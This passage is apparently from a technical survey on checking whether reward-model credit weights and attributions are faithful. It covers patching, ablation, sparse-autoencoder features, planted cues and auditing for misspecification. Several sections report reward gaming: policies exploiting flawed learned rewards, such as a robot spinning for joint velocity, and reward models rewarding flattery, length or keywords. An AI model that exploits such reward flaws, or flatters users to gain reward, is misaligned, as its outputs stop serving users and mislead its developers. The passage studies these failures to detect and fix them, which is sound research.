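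These choices could produce a negative correlation even in a model without any backup paths. For example, a model might have an early component that recognises an apology and a late component that carries this information to the final token. The apology is worth 2 points, and the response that contains it is slightly longer than the other. The early component contributes 0 at the final token, but patching it lowers the score by 2. The late component contributes 2, but patching it changes nothing because the patch doesn't reach the final token. Ranking the components by contribution therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by patching effect, even though both are essential.

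A fairer comparison would patch only the final position, using activations from the other response's final position. It would hold the norm's scale fixed and apply the same scale to both responses' contributions. The patching effect of the last MLP must then equal its contribution to the margin, which the tester can use to check the code. Any disagreement at other layers would come from how later components react to the patch.

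The tester could study early layers by patching particular words in pairs of equal length. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses prompts matched by length for a language model. For a reward model, replacing one phrase with another that has the same number of tokens would produce a suitable pair.

The comparison also needs many more pairs. Nadaf reports that patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair on one high-end processor, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours.

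McGrath and colleagues made a comparison much like this on a seven-billion-parameter language model. They measured both quantities at the final token for 1,209 prompts, holding the norm fixed when they calculated contributions. The two agreed reasonably well in late layers but poorly elsewhere. A fair test on reward models might therefore still find a large gap, but the gap should be smallest in the late layers, where Nadaf's results look most dramatic.

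The reward-lens results also include a test that looks causal but adds little. Nadaf added vectors for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, to the final token's vector and found that Skywork's score changed linearly with the amount added. By default, the software does this at the final layer, where the reward head takes a dot product, so the slope should be a constant times the concept's alignment with the reward direction. In the published figures, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment for all six concepts, so the test largely repeats the alignment measurement.

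### Backup pathways

Even a well-designed ablation can underestimate a component's role, because later components may compensate for the change. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs, which had been partly cancelling the original layer's contribution, also cancelled less once it was gone. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of what was lost.

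Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the output but ablating it lowers the output by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This compensation varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

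These experiments used language models. Reward models built from them may well compensate in similar ways, but this needs measuring.

A small ablation effect doesn't show that the intact model didn't use a component, because backup components may have taken over. The tester can ablate suspected backups together, although the number of combinations grows quickly. Ablating random components of the same kind helps show whether an effect is specific to the ones being tested. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) used this control when zeroing three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B. Without those heads, the model's accuracy on one reasoning task fell to chance when it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it got every answer right again, so an ablation result may apply only to the conditions of the test.

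### Unnatural internal states

Like masking words, ablation may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. For example, suppose the vector before the final norm is (4, 3), the norm divides it by its length, which is 5, and the reward direction picks out the first entry. The score is 0.8. One component wrote (1, 2), so it contributed 1/5 = 0.2. Removing it leaves (3, 1), which has a length of 3.16, and the score rises to 0.95. If the length were held at 5, the score would fall to 0.6, as the contribution predicts.

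Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could offset about 30 percent of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They examined one head closely on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head reduced the scale on all of these tokens, and replacing its output with its output from another text reduced the scale on 91 percent of them. They recommend holding the norm fixed, patching only particular paths between components, or avoiding zeroing.

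The reward-lens software can also flag unusual patched values by measuring how far they lie from ordinary ones, relative to the spread of the ordinary values. Its default threshold is a distance of 2, but in a space with 4,096 dimensions, even a typical value from a normal distribution lies at a distance of about 64. Unless the software rescales the distance, this threshold would flag almost everything. A tester should set the threshold by measuring the distances for unpatched values on texts that weren't used to estimate the spread.

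### SARM and sparse features

Backup pathways are a problem because many layers lie between most components and the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids this by placing the parts it aims to explain directly before the score. Its model, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea.

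Zhang and colleagues first train the autoencoder on vectors from the middle layer of a language model, taken at the last token of each sentence. They then discard all the layers above it, freeze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and train the lower layers and a set of feature weights on human preferences. If z_i is the activation of feature i at the response's final token and w_i is its weight, then

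R = Σ_i z_i w_i.

In the version built from an eight-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of 65,536 features can be active at once. The margin between responses A and B is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ_i w_i (z_i(A) − z_i(B)).

Each term is exactly what feature i adds to the margin. Setting w_i to zero changes the margin by that amount, and no later layer can compensate. The weights are therefore faithful by construction if we use them only to explain how the features combine into a score. As with ArmoRM's coefficients, a weight explains a preference only when multiplied by the difference in activation.

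The result also depends on how the tester switches a feature off. SARM keeps only the strongest features, so if one is suppressed before this selection, another takes its place. The change in reward would then differ from the suppressed feature's term in the formula.

The formula is exact whether or not the features are meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained feature layer with a randomly initialised one of the same size, the model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The trained features clearly helped, but the model still predicted preferences fairly well without them, so good predictions are weak evidence that the features mean what their labels suggest.

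### Testing the features' labels

Training could also change what a feature responds to. Zhang and colleagues freeze the layer that computes the features but continue to train the layers that feed it, so a feature that responded to compliments could end up responding to something else that people like. They label the features after this training, so the labels aren't outdated, but a feature may no longer represent a single idea.

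GPT-4o writes each feature's label by reading passages that activate the feature and describing what they have in common. The published examples don't always fit their labels. A feature labelled as ethical considerations activates on an offer to answer further questions, and one labelled as derogatory and offensive activates on a mild joke about nationalities in a bar. The longer version, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), lists the same sentence about reusable code under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". It also acknowledges that training does not guarantee that features will match human concepts.

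The feature labeled "Calculations and programming" might plausibly respond instead to a boxed final answer or to the way a solution concludes, since two of its three published examples end with a boxed answer. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a separate project. Some features distinguished high-reward from low-reward reasoning, but most of the difference reflected whether the solution was complete. A boxed answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward texts and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the words, without any internal values, ranked about 75 percent of new pairs correctly.

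Zhang and colleagues tested one feature by intervention. They chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. Under the formula, scores must change wherever the feature is active, so the result shows only that the feature is active mainly on the preferred safety responses. It could be detecting a standard refusal phrase instead of safety. A small change among the many other responses could also be invisible in their overall distribution.

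Testing a label requires new texts in which the named quality and its likely alternatives vary separately. For the calculation feature, one rewrite could remove the box and keep the calculation, and another could replace the calculation with a recipe and put the last line in a box. If the activation falls from 30 to 2 in the first rewrite but only to 28 in the second, "boxed answer" is the better label.

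## Checking the tests on cases with a known answer

With a real reward model, there is no record of what drove a score, so testers have nothing to check against when a deletion test and a rewrite test disagree about a credit weight. But they can first try both the weights and the tests on a case they have built so that they know what drives the score. Weights that miss an obvious driver in such a case deserve little trust on a real response. A deletion test that can't tell correct weights from random ones is no use for judging other weights. Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset was a small example of this approach.

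### Planting a token

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues developed a full protocol for text classifiers. They invented tokens that didn't occur in the original data, inserted them at random positions into copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to the inserted tokens alone. These synthetic examples made each training set 20 percent larger.

They then checked that the trained models used the tokens. On test texts that all contained a planted cue, every model was at least 99.7 percent accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50 percent accurate, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

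They also planted cues made of two tokens. In one version, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In the other, the order of the two tokens determined the label. They put single tokens from these pairs into some ordinary examples, without changing the label, to keep the models from treating any text with an odd token as special.

The table gives the share of planted tokens that each explanation method ranked at the very top, for film reviews of about 200 tokens. The LSTM is a recurrent network and BERT is a transformer.

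| Method and model | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. Even in the LSTM, its score fell to 0.35 on one of the two-token cues. This matters for token credit in reward models because Process-to-Token uses the same formula to estimate a token's influence when its null token is a vector of zeros.

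A score near 0.5 on a two-token cue can mean that a method nearly always finds one token but ranks the other far down. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how many of the top-ranked tokens must be checked to find both. For gradient size in the LSTM, the average was 26 tokens on a set of Wikipedia comments with the context cue. All their results come from one training run per model, so smaller differences between methods might not appear in another run.

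### Planting a cue in preference data

For a reward model, a tester can pick one response in each pair at random, insert an invented token and label that response as the preferred one, whatever people chose. The choice is random so that the token isn't correlated with the quality of the response. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models robust to irrelevant cues, proves that if a cue is perfectly correlated with real quality, no one can tell from preference data which of the two determines the label. A model trained on such data could use either, so the tester wouldn't know which one a faithful explanation should credit.

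The experiment in the same paper made a smaller change to the data. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 percent of the preferred responses and left the human choices as they were. They then sampled 8 or 64 new responses to a prompt, added the phrase to some at random, and recorded how often the response with the highest reward contained it. This happened more often with an ordinary reward model than with one trained using their method.

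The range of possible values helps in interpreting a result like this. If 10 percent of responses contain the phrase and it doesn't affect the model's scores, about 10 percent of the winners will contain it. If the model always scores responses with the phrase above those without it, the winner will contain the phrase whenever at least one of the 8 responses does, which happens 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57 percent of the time. With 64 responses, the upper limit is 99.9 percent.

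*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) reports that a small number of training examples with a spurious pattern can be enough for a learned reward to favour that pattern. Methods that aim at robustness don't necessarily remove this preference. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 prompts, each with a pair of matched responses, only one of which contained a keyword. Three reward models designed to be robust all favoured the keyword, and one of them, WARM, preferred the response containing "AI" in 96.8 percent of pairs.

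These experiments measured scores and choices. To check credit weights as well, a tester first has to confirm that the reward model uses the planted token by inserting it into responses, changing nothing else, and recording the change in score. If the score rises by about 3 points in nearly every response, and hardly changes in a model trained without the planted token, then faithful weights should assign credit to the token.

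### How often the weights should find it

Suppose each response has 200 tokens, one of them planted. A random ranking has a 5 percent chance of putting the planted token in the top ten. If the credit weights put it there in 120 of 200 pairs, their hit rate is 60 percent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 53 to 67 percent.

The weights place the token in the top ten far more often than chance would. But the tester has already confirmed that the token decides these preferences, and the weights still leave it out of the top ten in 40 percent of pairs. An auditor who used them to look for hidden cues would miss many of those cues.

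The weights may also hit an invented token because they favour rare tokens, whether or not the reward model used it. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines such preferences for particular words and positions across ten classifiers trained from different random starting points. Explanations of the same model differed between methods, so at least some of the bias came from the methods.

A decoy token can show whether the weights pick out the planted token merely because it is unusual. The tester invents a second token, puts it in preferred and rejected responses equally often, and confirms that inserting it doesn't change the score. Suppose that in the 200 pairs the weights place both tokens in the top ten 80 times, only the planted one 40 times, only the decoy 20 times and neither 60 times. The hit rates are then 60 percent for the planted token and 50 percent for the decoy, so most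 of the apparent success came from the tokens being unusual. The 10-point difference has a confidence interval of about 7.5 points either way.

The tester can also use the same pairs to check the deletion test itself. They make up two sets of weights, one with all the weight on the planted token and one with all the weight on the decoy, and run the test on both. Deleting the planted token should lower the margin much more than deleting the decoy. If it doesn't, the deletion is probably disturbing the model so much that the test can't detect correct weights.

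### Scripted teachers

For robot behaviour, a program can replace the human judge. In some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used a scripted teacher that added up the task's own rewards over each segment, with equal weight on every step, and preferred the segment with the larger total. The true time weights were therefore uniform. Kim and colleagues could have compared Preference Transformer's weights with these true weights, but they report only how well the trained policies performed.

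Verma and Metcalf had a similar opportunity, since their preferences were generated by hand-written reward functions. They looked at examples and judged that their attention weights picked out reasonable states. When they exaggerated the differences between the weights, the policies performed about the same. *PrefMMT* (2024) presents a later transformer for modeling preferences about robot behavior, and it also relies on plotted examples. In one, the attention weight on the actions rises when an ant robot flips over at step 53.

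Uneven weights would not prove that Preference Transformer had failed, even if the teacher weights every step equally, because different weights and rewards can fit the same preferences, as shown earlier. Suppose the task rewards in a three-step segment are 1, 2 and 3, so the teacher's average is 2. A model with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and rewards of 0.67, 2.67 and 4 gives the same score, and each step contributes the same amount as it does for the teacher.

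To find out more, a tester has to change the behaviour itself. The tester could edit a segment so that the task reward falls by 1 at an early step, then make a separate edit that lowers it by 1 at a late step, and rerun the model after each edit. Each edit lowers the teacher's total by 1. If the model's score also falls equally but the weights at the two steps are very different, the weights don't measure how much an event affects the score. If the score falls more where the weight is higher, the weights correctly reflect a difference between the model's scoring and the teacher's.

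A teacher can also have uneven weights by design. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes a short-sighted teacher that multiplies the reward at step t of H by γ^(H−t). With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the last ten steps carry 65 percent of the total weight, compared with 10 percent for a teacher that weights all steps equally. Training a separate model on each teacher's preferences would show whether the learned weights shift towards the end. If they don't, the model may have learned the same pattern in its rewards instead, so the tester still has to edit the segments.

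### Recovering the reward for each step

The most direct check is to hide the step rewards, train a model only on their totals and compare the step rewards it predicts with the hidden ones. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) did this for tasks in which the reward depends on the past. In one task, Key, a treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key in another zone. The model's input includes the agent's position but not whether it has the key.

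They compared a model without memory with three recurrent networks. The first network predicts the total after each step, and its step rewards are the differences between successive predictions, much as RED calculates token credits. The other two predict a reward for each step and add these up, and the third also has direct access to the current step. The table gives the mean squared errors, averaged over ten repeats, for Key and for a toy problem called Dial, in which each step turns a hidden dial that multiplies the reward.

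| Model | Key, total | Key, steps | Dial, total | Dial, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 | 5.49 | 0.954 |
| Memory, steps by subtraction | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.244 |
| Memory, steps added up | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.026 |
| Same, with direct access | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.022 |

On Key, the subtraction method predicted totals best but had ten times the step error of the last model. Its step error was 0.010 with a standard error of 0.008, so this comparison alone is weak. On Dial, its step error was about eleven times the last model's, and the gap is well outside the margin of error. Early and colleagues suggest this happens because the subtraction method's network never has to produce a step reward during training, so nothing corrects it when its partial totals are wrong. They also note that better predictions of totals don't guarantee better step rewards.

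Adding up explicit step rewards therefore worked well here, but the labels were the actual totals. A comparison contains less information because it shows only which total is larger. A reward model trained on comparisons might recover the step rewards less accurately, even from the same trajectories.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) hid the true reward in the same way but asked which features the learned reward relied on. They used a known reward function to generate 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. The input included features that the true reward didn't use, such as joint velocities. The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards and, for comparison,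 on the true ones.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the policy training. In the reaching task, the bad policy made the robot fold its arm and spin, yet it scored 45.0 while the good policy scored 3.4.

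Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could check gradient maps of the learned reward against it. In the reaching task, the map showed a slight positive gradient on joint velocity, which should have had none. Spinning produced such high velocities that this slight gradient added a lot of reward. A tester who ranked features only by their gradients on the original clips could easily have dismissed the velocity gradient.

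In the feeding task, the main error involved a feature that the reward was supposed to use. Most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a low *signed* difference between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A credit weight on the spoon's position would be faithful here and look sensible, even though the reward was badly wrong.

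Hiding a feature from the reward model is another way to test credit weights. When the reward model for feeding couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, and the model relied more on a joint angle and on parts of the action that did not affect the true reward. Correct credit weights for that model should shift towards those features.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that needs no planted cue. They replaced an image classifier's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new heat map with the original. If the map stays the same after the model loses everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

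Plain gradients changed when the model's layers were randomised, as they should. Two popular methods based on guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces a prediction back to the pixels, hardly changed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. For two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the rank correlation between the signed maps had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

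In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new models until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. An explanation that barely differs between a model trained on real labels and one trained on shuffled labels gives little information about how inputs relate to labels.

Some credit weights fail part of the first check by construction. Attention Based Credit takes its weights from the last attention layer, before the reward head, so randomising the reward head makes the scores meaningless but leaves the weights unchanged. In Preference Transformer, randomising the final step that turns each vector into a reward leaves every w_t unchanged. Neither result is a bug, but an informative comparison requires randomising the layers that compute the attention or training on shuffled preferences.

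Passing the randomisation test proves little, because numbers generated by scrambling the model's parameters would change completely after randomisation and still explain nothing. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on images that the researchers had assembled from several objects so that they knew which one determined the label. This is another reason to prefer cases with a known answer.

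### From planted cues to natural ones

Failure on a planted cue is better evidence than success of how credit weights will perform on real responses. An invented token that decides every preference is about the easiest cue to detect, so weights that miss it are unlikely to detect subtler ones.

A method that does well on one test may do much worse on a slightly harder one, as gradient times input did when its score fell from 1.00 to 0.35. Many natural cues also aren't tokens. In *UNMASK* (2026), most of the features found to separate preferred from rejected responses in the benchmark RewardBench 2 were structural, such as length, the number of list items and the amount of formatting.

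Natural cues also come mixed with other features. In *Alignment Tampering*, four reward models trained elsewhere tended to prefer the response *without* the keyword in matched pairs. But when the researchers sampled many responses and scored them all, the same models gave higher average rewards to those with the keyword, presumably because these responses differed in other ways too. A test on matched pairs would have missed this difference in average reward.

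Scripted teachers have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues found that their teacher often disagreed with people, partly because it ignored context such as the direction the robot was heading. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one way of training policies with Preference Transformer did much worse with scripted preferences than with human ones, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

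A tester can make the planted cases more like real ones by using a series of harder cues: one token, a pair of tokens, an ordinary phrase such as an apology, and finally a difference in length or formatting. The tester can also let the cue decide only 80 or 60 percent of the labels and leave the rest to human choices. If the hit rate falls from 95 percent to 40 percent as the cue becomes more natural, the 95 percent figure shouldn't be quoted for real responses. Starting from a copy of the reward model under investigation also helps, because the architecture and most of the learned behaviour stay the same, although the copy is still a different model once the cue is planted.

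### A protocol

Before training anything, the tester should write down the cue, the measure and the result that will count as a pass. The threshold depends on the purpose. For an audit that looks for hidden cues, a reasonable rule might require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 80 percent and the hit rate to be at least 30 points above the decoy's. Anyone who tries several attention heads or ways of averaging them should use half of the pairs to choose among them and report the result on the other half.

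The tester then trains at least five models from different random starting points and checks that inserting the cue changes each model's score. If a model didn't learn the cue, low credit weights on the cue aren't an error, so the tester should report that model separately.

Suppose the five models' hit rates, each from 200 pairs, are 48, 55, 60, 66 and 71 percent, with an average of 60. Treating the results as 1,000 independent pairs would give an uncertainty of 3 points either way. But the models differ by more than chance variation between pairs would explain, and calculating the uncertainty from the five hit rates gives 11 points. A claim about this kind of model should use the wider interval, from 49 to 71 percent. For a claim about one particular model, the tester should use only that model's pairs.

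The tester should run every test on random weights, uniform weights and the decoy as well as the real weights. Uniform weights have no ranking, so the tester has to break ties at random. The tester can also compare the weights from different runs, as suggested earlier for Preference Transformer. High agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, though, because weights that always favour the last token would agree perfectly across runs.

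When tests disagree, the tester should not simply side with the majority, since three kinds of deletion test may share one flaw. The planted cases help to decide which result to believe. If the weights correctly identify planted tokens but fail a deletion test on real pairs, the tester should check whether correct weights pass that test on the planted pairs. If they do, the weights being tested probably work for simple cues but not for whatever drives the real preferences. If they don't, the failure on real pairs is uninformative.

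Other disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Permuting Preference Transformer's weights may change the margin a lot while editing the highest-weighted moments changes it little. In that case, the weights affect the formula's output but don't mark the events that matter. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, as it would here with a threshold of 50 percent, the result is undecided, and the tester needs more training runs to call it a pass or a failure.

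## Using the results to find reward misspecification

Testers can tell whether credit weights are faithful by comparing them with measured effects. To find misspecification, they also need to judge whether the feature should raise the score. The table combines the two measurements with that judgement.

| Credit weight | Measured effect | Wanted feature | Unwanted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The model rewards it, and the weights show this | Misspecification, visible in the weights |
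| Low | Large | The model rewards it, but the weights miss this | Misspecification that the weights miss |
| High | None | False reassurance | False alarm |
| Low | None | The model may ignore something it should reward | No sign of a problem |

Whether the reward is misspecified depends only on a feature's effect on the score and on what people want. The weight shows whether someone who looked only at the heat map would have reached the right verdict. A faulty reward model looks sound when an unwanted feature has a large effect but a low weight, or when a wanted feature has no effect but a high weight. The sign of the effect also matters, because a model that lowers the score for a wanted feature is misspecified regardless of the effect's size.

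A missing effect can also come from the test. If every response in the test set is correct, correctness can't change any margin, so the tester has to make incorrect versions before concluding that the model ignores correctness.

An effect counts as large if it clearly exceeds the effect of a paraphrase, but its consequences depend on how strongly the developer trains the policy. By the earlier formula, an effect of 0.3 multiplies the odds between two responses by 1.35 when the penalty coefficient β is 1 and by 20 when β is 0.1. A slight reward for joint velocity was enough to make Tien and colleagues' robot spin. The tester should also measure the effect on the reward the policy will receive, which can differ from the score. Preference Transformer, for example, drops the weights when training the policy.

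### A flattering response, from heat map to verdict

In this invented case, a user shares a business plan and asks for an opinion. Response A opens with two sentences of praise and then mentions that the plan leaves out rent. Response B explains that rent is missing, without praise. The reward model scores A 1.2 higher than B. Half of the credit weight in A falls on the sentence about rent, so an auditor might conclude that the model rewards A for spotting the problem.

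The tester rewrites parts of A, using double rewrites as in RATE, and records how far the margin falls.

| Change to response A | Weight on the changed words | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Praise replaced with neutral remarks of the same length | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| Rent problem replaced with a harmless remark about rent | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Remaining sentences paraphrased | 0.44 | 0.1 |

The praise has a large effect despite its low weight, while the rent problem has a high weight but no more effect than a paraphrase. Someone reading the heat map would therefore miss what drives the preference and wrongly conclude that the rent problem, which ought to drive it, does.

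The tester repeats the rewrites on 200 prompts. Removing the praise lowers the margin by 0.8 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.92.

Some plans deserve praise, so the tester has people with business experience grade the plans without seeing the responses. If praise adds 0.9 to the score for weak plans and 0.7 for strong ones, the model rewards praise whether or not the plan deserves it. The tester then pairs a response that finds the flaw with one that misses it. The model prefers the response that finds the flaw in 85 percent of pairs when neither contains praise, but in only 58 percent when the other response flatters the user. Flattery has therefore made up for missing the flaw in about a quarter of the pairs, which is enough to call the reward misspecified. If β is 0.5, training would multiply the odds of a flattering response by about five.

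Similarly, Fein and colleagues counted a reward model as length-biased only if wordiness led it to score an incorrect answer above a correct one. A definition like this is easier to test than "length shouldn't matter", because some questions need long answers.

They also tested agreement with the user, which is similar to flattery. For each reward model, they took questions where it scored the correct option highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Credit weights on the response would be little help here, because they might highlight the answer whether the model rewards it for being correct or for matching the user's suggestion. Distinguishing the two requires changing the suggestion.

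### What people reward and what they say they want

Most people would agree that flattery shouldn't make up for a missed flaw. For other features, it is harder to tell what people want, and a faithful explanation of the reward model can't show this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them, then talked to chatbots. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

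Of the 12 text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, after controlling for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers took away 2.14. The survey of priorities didn't cover any of these.

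Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who called a quality important also rewarded it more. When they measured each quality with a text feature that an auditor can easily count, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality, the average association was 0.08 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, it was 0.93 points. People's stated priorities did correspond to something in their ratings, but the text features didn't capture it.

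Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to reward length, and credit weights could faithfully reflect this. It would still be unclear whether people wanted length itself or information, with length taken as a sign of it. If they wanted information, a policy could earn the reward by padding its answers. A developer can investigate by padding some responses with uninformative words and collecting new comparisons.

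The weight on length also varied between participants, averaging 0.23 on a standardised scale with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 percent of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. Participants whose written feedback in earlier conversations had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Someone deciding whether a reward for length is unwanted would therefore do better to ask users about length than about abstract qualities such as helpfulness.

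The study is observational, so length may partly stand in for features the researchers didn't measure. It also used models from late 2023 with a cap on response length, and people may feel differently about much longer answers.

### Searching for features that nobody thought to test

Comparing weights with effects works only for features that someone has chosen to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for other features without using credit weights. They used ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard, to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Depending on the model, there were about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji.

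In the smallest model, "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" were among the highest-scoring answers, with scores above 4. The lowest-scoring answers, with scores below −9, included slurs and words for violent crimes, but also "blacks" and "pathologist".

The scores also depended on the question's framing. They distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when the question was about the best or greatest thing, and the pattern reversed when it was about the worst. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences between bad responses because human judges are asked which response is better, never which is worse.

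Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this bias remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question, eight for "worst" and only two for "best".

The human ranking used for comparison with the models came from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the human ranking agreed on about 64 percent of pairs, and two models agreed on about 78 percent.

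The top-ranked item also varied between models. It was "Unconditional love" for five models, the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM, and "Sports bra" for another model. Sexual topics and "Black people" were among the items that people and models ranked most differently. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th among people and about 6,600th on average among the models. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the items, so some disagreement is expected.

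Credit weights on ordinary responses would have missed most of this, because they can mark only words in the response, and many of these tokens seldom appear in one. Even when one of these tokens is the whole response, it gets a weight of 1 whether the score is 4 or −9, because the weights must add up to 1.

But the search only identifies possible misspecification. One-word answers are unlike the responses that reward models usually learn from, and naming a group of people is an odd answer to the question. Christian and colleagues think that training against harmful responses may have taught the models to avoid words for some groups. In searches over short sequences of tokens, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest and the worst thing. A tester could check whether the bias affects ordinary use by swapping the group named in complete, harmless responses, such as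 health advice, and measuring the change in score.

Some differences between reward models may come from the language models that developers build them on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models. The Llama-based models started out favouring words related to agency, such as personal achievement, and the Gemma-based models favoured words related to communion, meaning connection with others. The gap narrowed as preference training continued. The study covered only these two kinds of value and two base models, but it suggests testers shouldn't assume that every bias comes from the preference data.

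### Removing an unwanted feature

Once the tester has confirmed an unwanted effect, the developer can retrain the reward model on different data or remove the feature from the finished model. Fein and colleagues tried removal. For length, they took the reward model's internal state just before the reward head for wordy and for concise correct answers. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that separates the two groups. They then replaced each internal state h with

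h − α (p · h) p,

where α = 1 removes the direction completely.

If the reward head is linear, with reward direction w, the repair changes the margin between responses A and B by

−α (w · p) (p · (h_A − h_B)).

If w · p is 0.3 and A lies 4 units further along p than B, removing the direction reduces the margin by 1.2. The removal is also a causal test, because if the margin changes, the score must have depended on the direction. The test doesn't prove that the direction represents only length, since wordy and concise answers may differ in other ways.

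The removal worked well on the oldest of the five models, which strongly favoured long responses. The rank correlation between its scores and response length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In a newer model that had penalised wordy correct answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected if the removal took away a penalty.

Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues treated any loss under five points as acceptable, which is generous because only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

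A repair can also remove useful information. In one test, Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence when they had ranked the correct answer first. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged. The repair failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

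The tester can't use credit weights to confirm a repair of this kind, because the repair, like randomising the reward head, leaves the weights of Attention Based Credit unchanged. The tester has to repeat the rewrites to see whether the effect of length has disappeared.

### Repeating the checks under optimisation

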